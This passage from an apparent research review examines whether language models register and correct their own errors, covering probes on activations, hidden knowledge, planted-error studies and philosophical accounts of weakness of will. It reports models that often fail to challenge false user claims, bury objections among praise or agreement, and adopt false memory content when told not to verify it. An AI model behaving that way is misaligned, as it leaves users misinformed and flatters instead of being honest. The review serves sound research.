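In both sets of planted-error experiments, the setup encouraged the model to check the text. Either the user's message contained only an answer to a question, or the prompt included an instruction to look for mistakes. This may partly explain why models correct errors in someone else's text but miss them in their own. Chen and colleagues raised the share of false claims that Qwen2.5-72B adopted from 3.3% to 70% by adding one sentence telling it to treat the memory block as true and not verify it.

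*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond when a user makes a false statement while asking for something else. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into 2,685 false statements in five languages. In one prompt, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In another, a student preparing for an exam mentioned the statement and asked for search terms or study resources. In a third, a professor asked for academic papers about it.

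When users asked for resources or papers, the models objected in 65.3% of their replies. Most models objected less often than when the prompt asked them to verify the statement, although two Qwen 3.5 models showed little difference. Models also challenged a statement less often if the user said it came from a textbook than if the user said it came from a friend.

When models did object, the objection was often easy to miss. Replies averaged 46.7 lines, with the objection in two or three of them, and 29.4% of all replies to these requests mixed objections with praise or agreement. In a study of 300 English and German speakers, participants reliably lowered their belief in a false statement only after reading an explicit refutation. A model can therefore know enough to reject a claim, do so when asked for a verdict, and still leave the user misinformed when asked for something else.

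The researchers also tried a version of Tsui's intervention, starting each reply with "Wait a minute". The models then pushed back more often, and in English some objected as often as when they were asked directly to verify. But some of the increase came from objections to true statements.

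## Is the error registered inside the model while it writes?

A model that does not correct its own error may still have some trace of it in its activations. Researchers can't tell whether it does from the model's text, because an error that it detected but never mentioned looks the same as one it missed. They therefore use a probe to look for the trace in the activations.

### How a probe works

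To build a probe for errors, a researcher runs a model on hundreds or thousands of problems and records its activations at one layer and one token, such as the equals sign in "327+471=". Each problem yields a long list of numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on. The researcher labels each problem by whether the model answered it correctly. A training program then picks weights and a constant *b* so that the score

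*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + … + *b*

comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. In the simplest case, the model itself doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new problems. Many papers report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A high AUROC means that a simple formula can predict errors from the activations, but the model may not use that information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compares a probe to a stethoscope, which lets a doctor hear a heartbeat that the patient can't.

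A probe can also predict errors that the model has not registered. If a model fails mostly on hard problems, a probe can predict wrong answers by picking up difficulty alone. A flexible probe might solve the problem itself, for example by finding 327 and 471 in the activations and adding them. To show that a model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the output changes, as Tsui did by subtracting the role direction.

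### Before the model states an answer

Kirin looked for early signs of a coming error in the reasoning of Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. The model answered logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". A probe trained on activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer, predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote were barely better than chance as a predictor (0.515).

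Much of this signal may reflect how difficult the question is. On a second set of 1,164 questions with longer proofs, the probe alone reached 0.683, while those token probabilities combined with simple facts about each question, such as its number of rules, reached 0.681. To rule out difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong responses to the same question, and the probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

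However, a language model that Kirin trained to read the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was already in the text. The wrong response also tended to state its answer sooner, and the probe did well mainly on pairs where that happened. The probe may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer early rather than any particular mistake. On school maths, it chose correctly in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance.

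Kirin then tried to improve the answers by adding directions to the activations during generation. None of seven ways of choosing the direction consistently changed how often the model was right. The tests were small, and the directions came from older probes, not the one that read the first 48 tokens.

### At the equals sign

A more specific signal appears in simple sums. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and recorded its activations at the equals sign, the last token before the answer. One probe learned to predict the first digit the model would write, and another learned to predict the first digit of the true sum.

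The ten digits lie roughly on a circle in the model's deeper layers, so a probe that computes a single weighted sum did badly. A circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as coordinates and converts the resulting angle to a digit. Each digit covers 36 degrees, so an angle of 108 degrees stands for 3.

In the last few layers, both circular probes were right about 90% of the time or more. The model got about half of these sums wrong. Even if all the second probe's mistakes were on those sums, it would still have found the true digit in about 80% of them. If the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make an error. Most error detectors based on this idea were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

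The probe does not seem to be doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues found that a probe at layer 5 could read each digit of the two numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, so a probe that added the numbers itself should also succeed there. But the probes found the true sum reliably only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model probably has a partial, noisy version of the right result, which it sometimes fails to turn into the right digit.

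A detector trained on plain sums then checked 685 steps in solutions to school maths problems and flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, a program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and the equation up to the equals sign. The best of five messages fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%), while a more strongly worded one fixed only 16. Four of the five messages left all 22 wrongly flagged steps unchanged.

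The signal was present before the model wrote the first digit, but asking for a second attempt rarely helped. The repeated equation contains the same two numbers, so the model probably does much the same computation and writes the same digit. The message marks the step as suspect but does not include the right digit, which the second probe could often have predicted. Sun and colleagues' experiment does not show whether changing the activations directly would have worked better.

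### Just after a wrong step begins

In longer problems, a model can also go wrong by choosing the wrong thing to compute. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in models trained from scratch on computer-generated word problems with only correct solutions. All results are remainders after division by 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy. In one problem, which asks how many backpacks Central High has, the model must define two other quantities before it can work out the school's number of film studios. The most common error is to start defining a quantity before the ones it depends on, for example by writing "Define Central High's Film Studio as" before defining those two.

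The probe reads the activations just after the word "as" and predicts whether the model can compute that quantity yet. It was right for 99% of quantities overall, but it detected only about 60% of the model's mistakes. The 99% includes many quantities that are easy to classify, while the mistakes presumably fall on the hard ones.

Ye and colleagues' explanation is that, before writing the name, the model may wrongly treat the quantity as ready to compute. Once it has written the name, it turns to computing the value, which requires the missing inputs. The signal therefore comes too late to prevent the wrong start but early enough to stop the model from continuing from it.

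To use this signal, a program ran the probe after every sentence. If the probe found an error, the program deleted the sentence and had the model rewrite it with some randomness, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, harder than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% to 80%. The gain is small for a probe that detects over half the mistakes. Errors can occur at many points in a solution, and each retry samples from the same probabilities that produced the error.

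But the probe misses some errors, and accuracy rose much further when Ye and colleagues replaced it with a perfect error detector. The model could therefore often find a correct step if the detector kept rejecting the wrong ones.

Teaching correction from the start produced larger gains. In new training solutions, a program inserted the name of a quantity that the model couldn't yet compute, followed by a special token meaning "go back" and then the correct step. The models trained on the same number of tokens as before, so they saw fewer problems. The table gives their accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems.

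| Chance of an inserted error at each step | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77.7% |
| 5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 90.6% |
| 50% | 93.6% |

At the 50% rate, accuracy reached 94.8% when the training program didn't reward the model for reproducing the inserted errors. Even without this precaution, the errors did little harm. Models trained at a 20% rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct continuation was still much more likely than an error at each step.

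Teaching models to correct errors after their original training was harder. Ye and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune models trained only on correct solutions. This didn't significantly improve accuracy, and with very few added weights it made the models worse. Training all the weights worked, but took about as much data as the original training had. A tiny adjustment had been enough to build the probe, so in these models detecting an error was much easier to learn than correcting one.

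Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that practice on planted errors did little to help a model with the errors it makes naturally. Ye and colleagues planted errors throughout the original training, and their problems allow essentially one kind of error, which a program can imitate well. Either difference could explain why Ye and colleagues got the better result. They don't claim that their artificial data would directly improve commercial models.

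### Right answers that a model never writes

When a model gets a fact wrong, its activations may still contain the right answer. Sun and colleagues cite *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that they often do. Orgad and colleagues also had a probe pick the best of 30 answers written by a model. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues regard such findings as hints of hidden knowledge, not proof. A probe that judges one answer at a time may only be detecting uncertainty, and knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one.

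They therefore define knowledge by comparing answers to the same question. Take every pair made of one right answer and one wrong answer, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average *K* than any score based on its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong. The activation-based score came from a probe trained on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could answer.

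One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives some of the scores for Gemma 2 9B. The first score is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second is the probability that it answers "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Candidate | Correct? | Writing it | "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
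| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe scored both correct answers higher than all four wrong ones. But its highest score was 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would have rejected all six, including the two correct ones.

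Across all models and question types, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output score's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best output score was always the probability of "True", so even without a probe, these models were better at judging the candidates than at producing them.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so most of these answers must have been less likely than that.

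The right answer is often missing from a model's own answers, which limits what the model can gain by choosing among them. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. When the right answer was added wherever it was missing, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time. A perfect judge choosing among only the sampled answers would have been right 44.3% of the time, so the probe also passed over many right answers that the models had written. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed some of those.

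These results don't show that the model had the right answer available while it was writing. The probe read the activations after the model had received the question and a complete candidate answer. "Volvo Buses" may produce a recognisable pattern only once those words are in the input. Similarly, there is a stage of training when a model can verify a fact but can't yet generate it.

### When the model can do the sum but not check it

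The four small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied had the opposite problem. They computed sums such as 5 + 8 correctly every time but often accepted a wrong result, probably because their digit check runs before the sum is finished.

Each test asked a model to label short solutions as valid or invalid. The solutions came in pairs, one faulty and one correct, and a pair counted only if the model labelled both correctly. When the faulty solution's arithmetic result differed from its final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the models labelled between 61% and 99% of pairs correctly. When the two matched, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", all the models had great difficulty. Qwen-2.5-1.5B labelled only 12.4% of these pairs correctly, because it usually called the faulty solution valid.

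Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads respond strongly when the digits of the two results match. To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen on a solution in which both results were 16, but replaced the activations of six heads with those recorded from a solution in which the results differed. This changed the model's verdicts.

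They also made the computed sum available to the check. Qwen processes 16 as two tokens, "1" and "6". All the sums lie between 10 and 19, so the right and wrong results share their first digit. At the token "1", the higher layers predict the next digit, which is 3 for 5 + 8. The researchers took the activations from layer 22 at the first digit and added them to layer 1 at the second, where the solution has 6. The middle layers could then presumably compare the 6 with the model's own 3.

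Bertolazzi and colleagues report that accuracy improved by around 81%. This must mean percentage points, since a relative gain of that size from a starting accuracy of 12.4% would be small. Because each pair contains a correct solution, the model couldn't have achieved this by calling every solution invalid. Accuracy on solutions with only one wrong number did not fall much.

The model had the information, but it reached the checking layers too late, and moving it corrected the model's verdict. However, the experiment covered only additions of two single digits in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers introduced the errors. The intervention changed how a model judged a finished sum, which the models never had trouble producing.

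### A verdict hidden by a threshold

A model's output probabilities may also contain a usable verdict even when the model gives the wrong one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

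Just before a model picks a token, it gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES to get a margin that is positive when the answer is YES. Without any probe, this margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89.

The model still answered YES every time because every margin was positive. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.5. The model answers YES to both, although it favours YES more strongly for the valid one. If the cut-off is 2.93 instead of zero, it answers YES to the first and NO to the second. Villuri and colleagues held out each of 30 types of argument in turn, set the cut-off using the other 29, and tested it on the one held out. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

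Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, with accuracy at 81.4%. The examples mostly preserved the ranking of the conclusions but moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost zero. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, perhaps because the extra tokens gave it more computation.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes in which a model's answers can be uninformative.

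| Regime | Does the margin separate right from wrong? | Does a probe? | What can recover the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | A different cut-off |
| Concealed | No | Yes | Access to the activations |
| Absent | No | No | Nothing, because there is no verdict to find |

The logic task was mostly a case of miscalibration. The probe did better than the margin by 0.076 in the smallest model, but by only about 0.01 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper finds that a small amount of concealment remains.

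To find a case where the verdict is absent, researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant had ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone could not reveal the answer. On longer paths, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, little better than chance. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, they scored 0.59 and 0.70.

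A cut-off can't repair every failure. When the prompt required "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin fell to 0.03 in one version. The ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so the information was there but attached to the wrong letters. Another problem was that 113 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,200 free-form replies contained neither YES nor NO.

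The cut-off may also help explain why detection rates vary so much between models and prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for example, flagged few of its quiz answers, whether right or wrong. If its margins follow the normal curves that d′ assumes, a cut-off halfway between the two curves would flag about 80% of the wrong answers instead of 32%, but also 20% of the right ones instead of 2%. That would add about 12 correct flags and 14 false ones per 100 answers, because most of its answers were right. Moving the cut-off adds no information, and it helped Qwen3-0.6B so much because that model had never output NO.

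### What the text already gives away

Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions instead of judging them. In this ordinary setting, probes on the activations appeared to predict which answers were right, but ten visible features of the answers, such as length, format and completeness, did as well or better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features scored 0.95 to 0.97 and the probes 0.82 to 0.84, depending on how strictly judges marked the answers. The models often failed by writing fragments, so wrong answers were easy to recognise from their form.

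The way researchers label answers can also create a false signal. A label based on shared keywords partly measures wording, so a probe can predict the label by detecting that wording. In the verification task, some of the signal came from the conclusions alone, since a probe scored 0.82 even when the model saw no premises, compared with 0.96 when it did. For conclusions that swapped the roles of people or things but kept the same words, it scored 0.59 without premises and 0.92 with them, so there the model had to use the premises.

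These controls weaken Kirin's early signal the most, since a reader of the text matched it. Sun's probes ran before the answer existed and could predict the true digit, which the difficulty of a sum can't explain. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question and also scored them by the probability of "True", which is close to the YES-NO margin. That score explains most of the apparent hidden knowledge in Llama but leaves a large gap in Gemma. But their main comparison has no baseline that reads only the text of each answer, so part of the gap could come from the form of the answers.

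### Which signals come in time, and which change the output

A signal can help a model avoid or correct an error only if it exists before the answer is complete and affects what the model writes.

| Study | Where the probe or margin finds the signal | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin | In the first 48 tokens of reasoning | The activations, with no consistent effect on answers |
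| Sun and colleagues | At the equals sign, before the result | The prompt, after a flagged step |
| Ye and colleagues | Partway through the wrong step | The text, by deleting flagged steps |
| Gekhman and colleagues | After a complete candidate answer | The choice among finished answers |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | While the model reads a finished sum | The activations, which changed the verdict |
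| Villuri and colleagues | Just before the verdict | The cut-off applied to the margin |

The first three signals appear early enough for the model to use them. The strongest evidence is from arithmetic and from Ye's artificial problems, where a probe can locate a particular error before the model has finished the step. But Sun and Ye did not alter the signal. A separate program read it and triggered another attempt, so their small gains measure how well the model does on a retry and don't show that the signal affects the model's next token.

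Bertolazzi and colleagues give the clearest evidence that changing an internal signal changes the output, but the output they tested was a verdict on someone else's sum. Moving Villuri's cut-off also improves verdicts, without altering the model's activations. Tsui's role direction changed whether models corrected an error, but it represents whose turn the text belongs to, not whether the text is wrong.

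None of these experiments improved an answer by strengthening the model's own error signal while it was writing. Ye's pretraining comes closest, because the trained models went back and corrected themselves without outside help. Ye and colleagues didn't analyse the internal computations behind those corrections, so it is unclear whether the models rely on the signal the probe had found.

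## Does what a model knows as a judge reach what it writes?

The claim that a model's judgment fails to reach its answers rests on an argument from behaviour, with four premises:

1. The model judges its answer to be wrong.
2. That judgment expresses something the model knows.
3. The model already knew it while writing the answer.
4. The model wrote the answer anyway.

The conclusion is that the model's evaluative knowledge, meaning whatever lets it tell right answers from wrong ones, did not reach its generator. We can call this reasoning the disconnection argument.

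### Does a rejection express knowledge?

The snowballing experiments support the first premise, because GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had made. But whether a model rejects an answer also depends on the wording of the question. Villuri and colleagues had five small models judge conclusions under different phrasings, answer labels and option orders, for 120 combinations of model and prompt. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average YES-NO margin moved away from the cut-off (rank correlation −0.93). The models' ranking of valid above invalid conclusions varied much less. So a model can reject an answer under one wording and accept it under another, even when it separates valid from invalid conclusions almost equally well under both.

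A model's rejection of an answer shows knowledge only if the model would have accepted the answer had it been correct. GPT-3.5 failed this test on a question about yogurt. It had correctly answered $75, but when the prompt told it to find problems with that answer, it reported a mistake.

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method, so a model may know a fact when scored as a validator but not when scored as a generator. This describes a gap between the two roles, but doesn't show that knowledge failed to pass from one to the other. Their full definition also averages over all phrasings of a question, but they tested only one phrasing of each question to save computation.

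A model can also know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Gemma 3 27B, for example, replaced most of the wrong quiz answers it flagged with other wrong ones. If it had used its judgment of those answers while writing, it could have avoided them or said that it didn't know, but it still wouldn't have known the right ones.

### Did the model know while it was writing?

A model's parameters don't change between writing an answer and judging it, so the model already has the ability to judge when it writes. But a model that can check sums has not necessarily checked the sum it is writing. The third premise requires the model to have a judgment about the particular answer it is writing, or equivalent information, while it chooses tokens.

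A model checking its finished answer has information that it lacked when it started writing. When GPT-4 began its reply about whether 9677 is prime with "no", it had not yet written the numbers 13 and 745. Showing that 9677 is prime can take 25 divisions, one for each prime up to 97, while checking whether 13 is a factor takes only one. GPT-4 could therefore pass the check even if it did not know that 9677 is prime when it wrote "no".

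The premise is more plausible a few words later, just before the model writes "13". The model gives that token a probability, and the computation behind it could in principle include a test of whether 13 divides 9677. Nobody has looked for such a test in GPT-4. The best evidence for the third premise comes from three-digit addition, where Sun and colleagues could predict the true first digit from Gemma 2 2B's activations at the equals sign, even for many sums the model was about to get wrong.

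Even when a probe can read the right digit from a model's activations, the model may not know that digit. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything.

A model's beliefs could also change as text is added to its input, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They leave open how far such beliefs must agree over time. Hofweber and colleagues apply norms of coherence only to beliefs held at the same time. They argue that norms for revising beliefs don't yet apply to models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. On either view, a model that writes 84 and later rejects it has not necessarily contradicted itself.

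### Did it write the answer anyway?

The fourth premise is that the written answer is the one the model gives the highest probability. When the software samples tokens at random, it sometimes produces an answer that the model gives a low probability. Always picking the most likely token doesn't remove the problem, because the most likely answer may not start with the most likely token. Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 40% and "Paris" 35%, and continues "New" with "York" or "Delhi" equally often. "Paris" is the most likely complete answer, at 35% against 20% each for "New York" and "New Delhi", but the software picks "New".

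Even if all four premises hold, the knowledge may have reached the answer but been too weak to change it. Suppose that after "5 × 16 =" the model gives 96 a logit three points higher than it gives 80, and that an error signal cuts this lead to two. If these are the only candidates, the probability of 96 falls from 95% to 88%, so the model will still usually write 96.

The argument is also based only on failures. If a model's evaluative knowledge stops it from writing a wrong answer, there is no error to judge. Answers that a model writes and then rejects can show that its judgment sometimes fails to prevent an error, but not how often it succeeds. To measure that, researchers would have to disable the judgment and count the additional errors.

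### Five accounts of the gap

There are at least five ways to explain why a model writes an answer that it later rejects:

- **Formed on asking.** The verdict doesn't exist until a prompt calls for it.
- **Lost at readout.** The activations contain the verdict, but it doesn't come through in the tokens.
- **Outweighed.** The verdict affects the next token, but the likeliest continuation of the text wins.
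- **Gated by speaker.** The model uses the verdict on other people's text and not on its own.
- **No single knower.** Writing and judging are separate abilities, and no common store of knowledge lies behind both.

The table gives what each account leads us to expect.

| Account | Check in a fresh conversation | Adding "Wait" | Probe during writing | Moving the yes/no cut-off | Corrections without a flag |
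|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formed on asking | No better than asking in the old one | Helps by starting a check | Finds no verdict | Improves verdicts only | Come from re-solving |
| Lost at readout | No particular advantage | Helps only if it changes the readout | Finds the error | Recovers verdicts | Possible, if the signal reaches the answer but not the verdict |
| Outweighed | Helps, since the old text no longer pulls | Helps by making a correction likely | Finds the error | Changes few answers | Occur when the error is implausible enough |
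| Gated by speaker | Helps if the answer seems to be someone else's | Helps only by weakening the gate | Finds the error and the speaker | Different cut-offs for different speakers | Rare in the model's own turn |
| No single knower | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Finds separate signals | Improves verdicts only | Common, since fixing doesn't need the judge |

If a model forms its verdict only when asked for one, the third premise is false, and the model had no verdict to use while writing. The invented-cure experiments fit this account, since models could recognise a cure before they could name it. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends a similar view of people, that their confidence in a claim can be highly sensitive to context. But a classifier could predict Gemma's verdict on its quiz answers before the prompt requested one. A looser version of the account,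 in which the verdict forms once the model has a finished answer to read, is consistent with that result but not with the error signal at the equals sign.

The idea that verdicts are lost at readout fits Qwen3-0.6B well, which answered YES to everything even though its margins separated valid from invalid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues found much the same bias in the version not yet trained as an assistant, so assistant training didn't create it. Larger models lose less at readout. Qwen3-4B gave 82 wrong verdicts out of 1,200. A probe trained on other types of argument got about 52 of those right, but it got about 30 others wrong that the model had got right, for a net gain of about 22.

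These figures measure verdicts, but the disconnection argument requires evidence that models fail to use what they know when writing answers. The best candidate is Sun and colleagues' finding that they could predict the true digits. On quiz questions, using a probe to choose among a model's sampled answers did little to improve the results.

Snowballing suggests that models often write the most likely continuation even when it is false, since an explanation that fits a wrong first word has to be false. This would also explain why "Wait" helps, as it makes a correction a natural next step, and why models recover more often from large planted errors than from small ones. But pressure from earlier text can't explain why a model makes an error in the first place, only why it keeps to it. Models were also hardly better than chance at choosing among their own finished answers, even though no earlier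 text committed them to one. Song found that reviewing an answer in a fresh conversation had no clear advantage over reviewing it once in the original conversation, although the errors in that test were planted.

The main evidence for gating by speaker is Tsui's experiment, in which subtracting the role direction made Llama-3.1-8B correct more errors in its own turn. But gating can't be the whole explanation. Adding "Wait" restored most corrections while barely moving the activations along that direction, and Llama-3.3-70B often reached the right answer without mentioning that its own reasoning contained a false claim. Small models also left most of their natural errors uncorrected even when Tsui attributed those errors to a user.

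A model may instead have no single store of knowledge that it uses both to write answers and to judge them. Rodriguez and colleagues state that language models lack an internally consistent belief about the answers to a problem, but this is a caveat to their theorem, and they don't test it. Bertolazzi and colleagues offer some support, because the models they studied checked a sum in different layers from those that finished computing it.

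The two abilities probably share some knowledge, however, even if they don't share all of it. GPT-4's answers as generator and validator agreed on 95% of trivia questions, and training a generator to follow its validator can improve the generator, as RankAlign did on categories. This account is also the hardest to refute, because almost any pattern of results across tasks fits it. It can be tested only if researchers specify the abilities and predict which tasks will separate them.

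### What a correction without a verdict implies

Claude 3 Haiku fixed at least 28 errors that it did not flag in a separate check. For Gemma, an estimated 6 or so of every 16 corrected errors were in answers it had just accepted. A model can therefore improve an answer without first flagging an error, and its failure to flag one doesn't show that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

A detection rate alone can't show whether a model lacks the knowledge to correct the errors it misses. A model that flags 10% of its errors may know nothing about the other 90%, or it may have knowledge that would lead it to a better answer on a second attempt.

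It also makes a missing verdict weaker evidence that what a model knows as a judge doesn't reach what it writes. That knowledge could improve the model's answers directly, for instance by making a false product less likely, without ever taking the form "this is wrong". A study that looks for verdicts in the text would then miss the connection.

### Is it weakness of will?

A model that writes an answer it rejects may seem weak-willed, like a person who does something they judge to be a mistake. Philosophers have long disputed whether weakness of will is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Plato's Socrates claimed that nobody who knows or believes that another course is better continues on their current one.

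Donald Davidson's *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) gives three conditions for a weak-willed, or "incontinent", action. The person does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. The person must hold this judgment when acting, so having decided on the better course earlier isn't enough.

People can act against their better judgment without being tempted. In Davidson's example, a man who has just relaxed in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong and getting up might spoil his sleep, so he concludes that he would do better to stay in bed. But he feels so strongly that he ought to brush them that he gets up and does it anyway.

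The language-model evidence rarely meets these conditions.

| Condition | What the experiments show |
|---|---|
| The action is intentional | No direct evidence. The software picks tokens from probabilities |
| The agent believes an alternative is open | Most plausible when a prompt invites a revision |
| The agent holds the contrary judgment while acting | Usually unmet, because the verdict comes after the answer |

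A person intentionally acts against their own judgment only if they also know that the act is one they think is wrong. Donald Davidson imagines a man who thinks it wrong to send a valentine to Marjorie Morningstar but sends one to Marjorie Eveningstar, not knowing that she is the same woman. He means to send the valentine, but he doesn't mean to do what he thinks is wrong. Similarly, o4-mini broke a rule without knowing it, rather than against its own judgment, when its prompt forbade questions from the test. It reused the lily-pad puzzle after wrongly concluding that the puzzle wasn't on the test.

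A closer case comes from the multiplication experiments by Wu and colleagues. Their Qwen2.5 model sometimes wrote that it had made a mistake and then produced another wrong step, occasionally the same one. The stated judgment came before the new attempt, so the timing fits weakness of will. But the researchers had trained the model to write those words. Aristotle, whom Donald Davidson discusses, compared one kind of knowledge in weak-willed people to a drunk man muttering the verses of Empedocles, and the model's admission may be a similar recitation. Also, judging that a step is wrong doesn't supply the right one, and someone who tries to fix a sum and fails is not weak-willed.

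Donald Davidson's puzzle depends on a link between judgment and motivation. He holds that people who judge one action better than another want to do it more, and that if they believe themselves free to do either and act intentionally, they do the one they want more. Together these seem to rule out the toothbrushing. The puzzle is how this link could fail in a person, but we don't know that a language model has such a link. Herrmann and Levinstein say it is unclear whether models have preferences at all. A model could tend strongly to continue its text consistently without any matching tendency to be right.

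Davidson's solution offers a useful comparison. According to the thesis *Davidson on Actions*, the weak-willed agent reaches a judgment that takes all considerations into account, but bases the unconditional judgment about what to do on a competing reason instead. The thesis adds that Davidson explains this inner inconsistency by dividing the mind into parts. A divided mind resembles the account with no single knower, but the resemblance is no evidence that a model has beliefs and desires to divide.

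### Skill, competence and performance

Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), describes the gap without assuming a conflict of motives. Knowing that 84 is wrong is knowing a fact, while working out 68 takes skill. Ryle argued that intelligent action can't always require thinking of a rule first, because thinking of the rule can itself be done well or badly, and so would need another rule. By the same reasoning, a model doesn't have to consult a verdict before it can write a good answer, which fits well with the cases where it corrects an error without flagging it.

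Ryle's view also gives a reason to expect the two roles to overlap, since he thought that a competent critic needs some skill in what he criticises, although less than a good performer has. This applies to addition, where a model may have to compute a sum to check it. It applies less well to the invented cures, because a model can recognise a name without being able to produce it.

Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, from *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), suggests another explanation. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge under limits such as memory and attention. A fluent speaker can know the grammar of a long sentence and still lose track of it. Similarly, GPT-4 may have had the competence to answer the flight questions but not enough computation before its first word. Its errors almost disappeared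 when it could reason first, as we would expect if the limit was on performance.

This explanation works less well for Gemma's quiz answers. Wrong answers mostly stayed wrong after Gemma had flagged them, so there is no sign that it had the competence to name the right ones. The validator doesn't show competence directly either, because giving a verdict is also a performance. Qwen3-8B's verdicts, for example, were more accurate when the researchers read them from the margin than when the model replied freely. If we treat every failure as a performance error, no result could count against the claim of competence.

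Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that we can excuse some exceptions when we attribute a belief to a person. For example, a man who believes the ice is thin might not warn other skaters because he can't see them. But if we excuse every exception, we can attribute any belief to anyone. Roughly, Schwitzgebel would reject an excuse that makes the attribution useless for prediction. Lack of time to reason is an acceptable excuse for GPT-4 by this test, because we can predict from it that extra reasoning will help.

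### In-between beliefs

Schwitzgebel's example of Ben is close to the disconnection problem. Ben reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realises he must take another route. The next day he drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only when he sees it. The day after, he does it again. A model may likewise use what it knows about an error only once it has the finished answer to read.

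Schwitzgebel rejects four descriptions of such people. Ben might be said to believe what he would say on reflection (that the bridge is closed), or what his driving suggests, or each in turn, or both at once. For Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions to speak, act, infer and feel in certain ways, and Ben has only some of those that go with believing the bridge is closed. His is an in-between case, so a careful description lists what he does in which circumstances, though a plain yes or no to whether he believes it may still serve a particular purpose.

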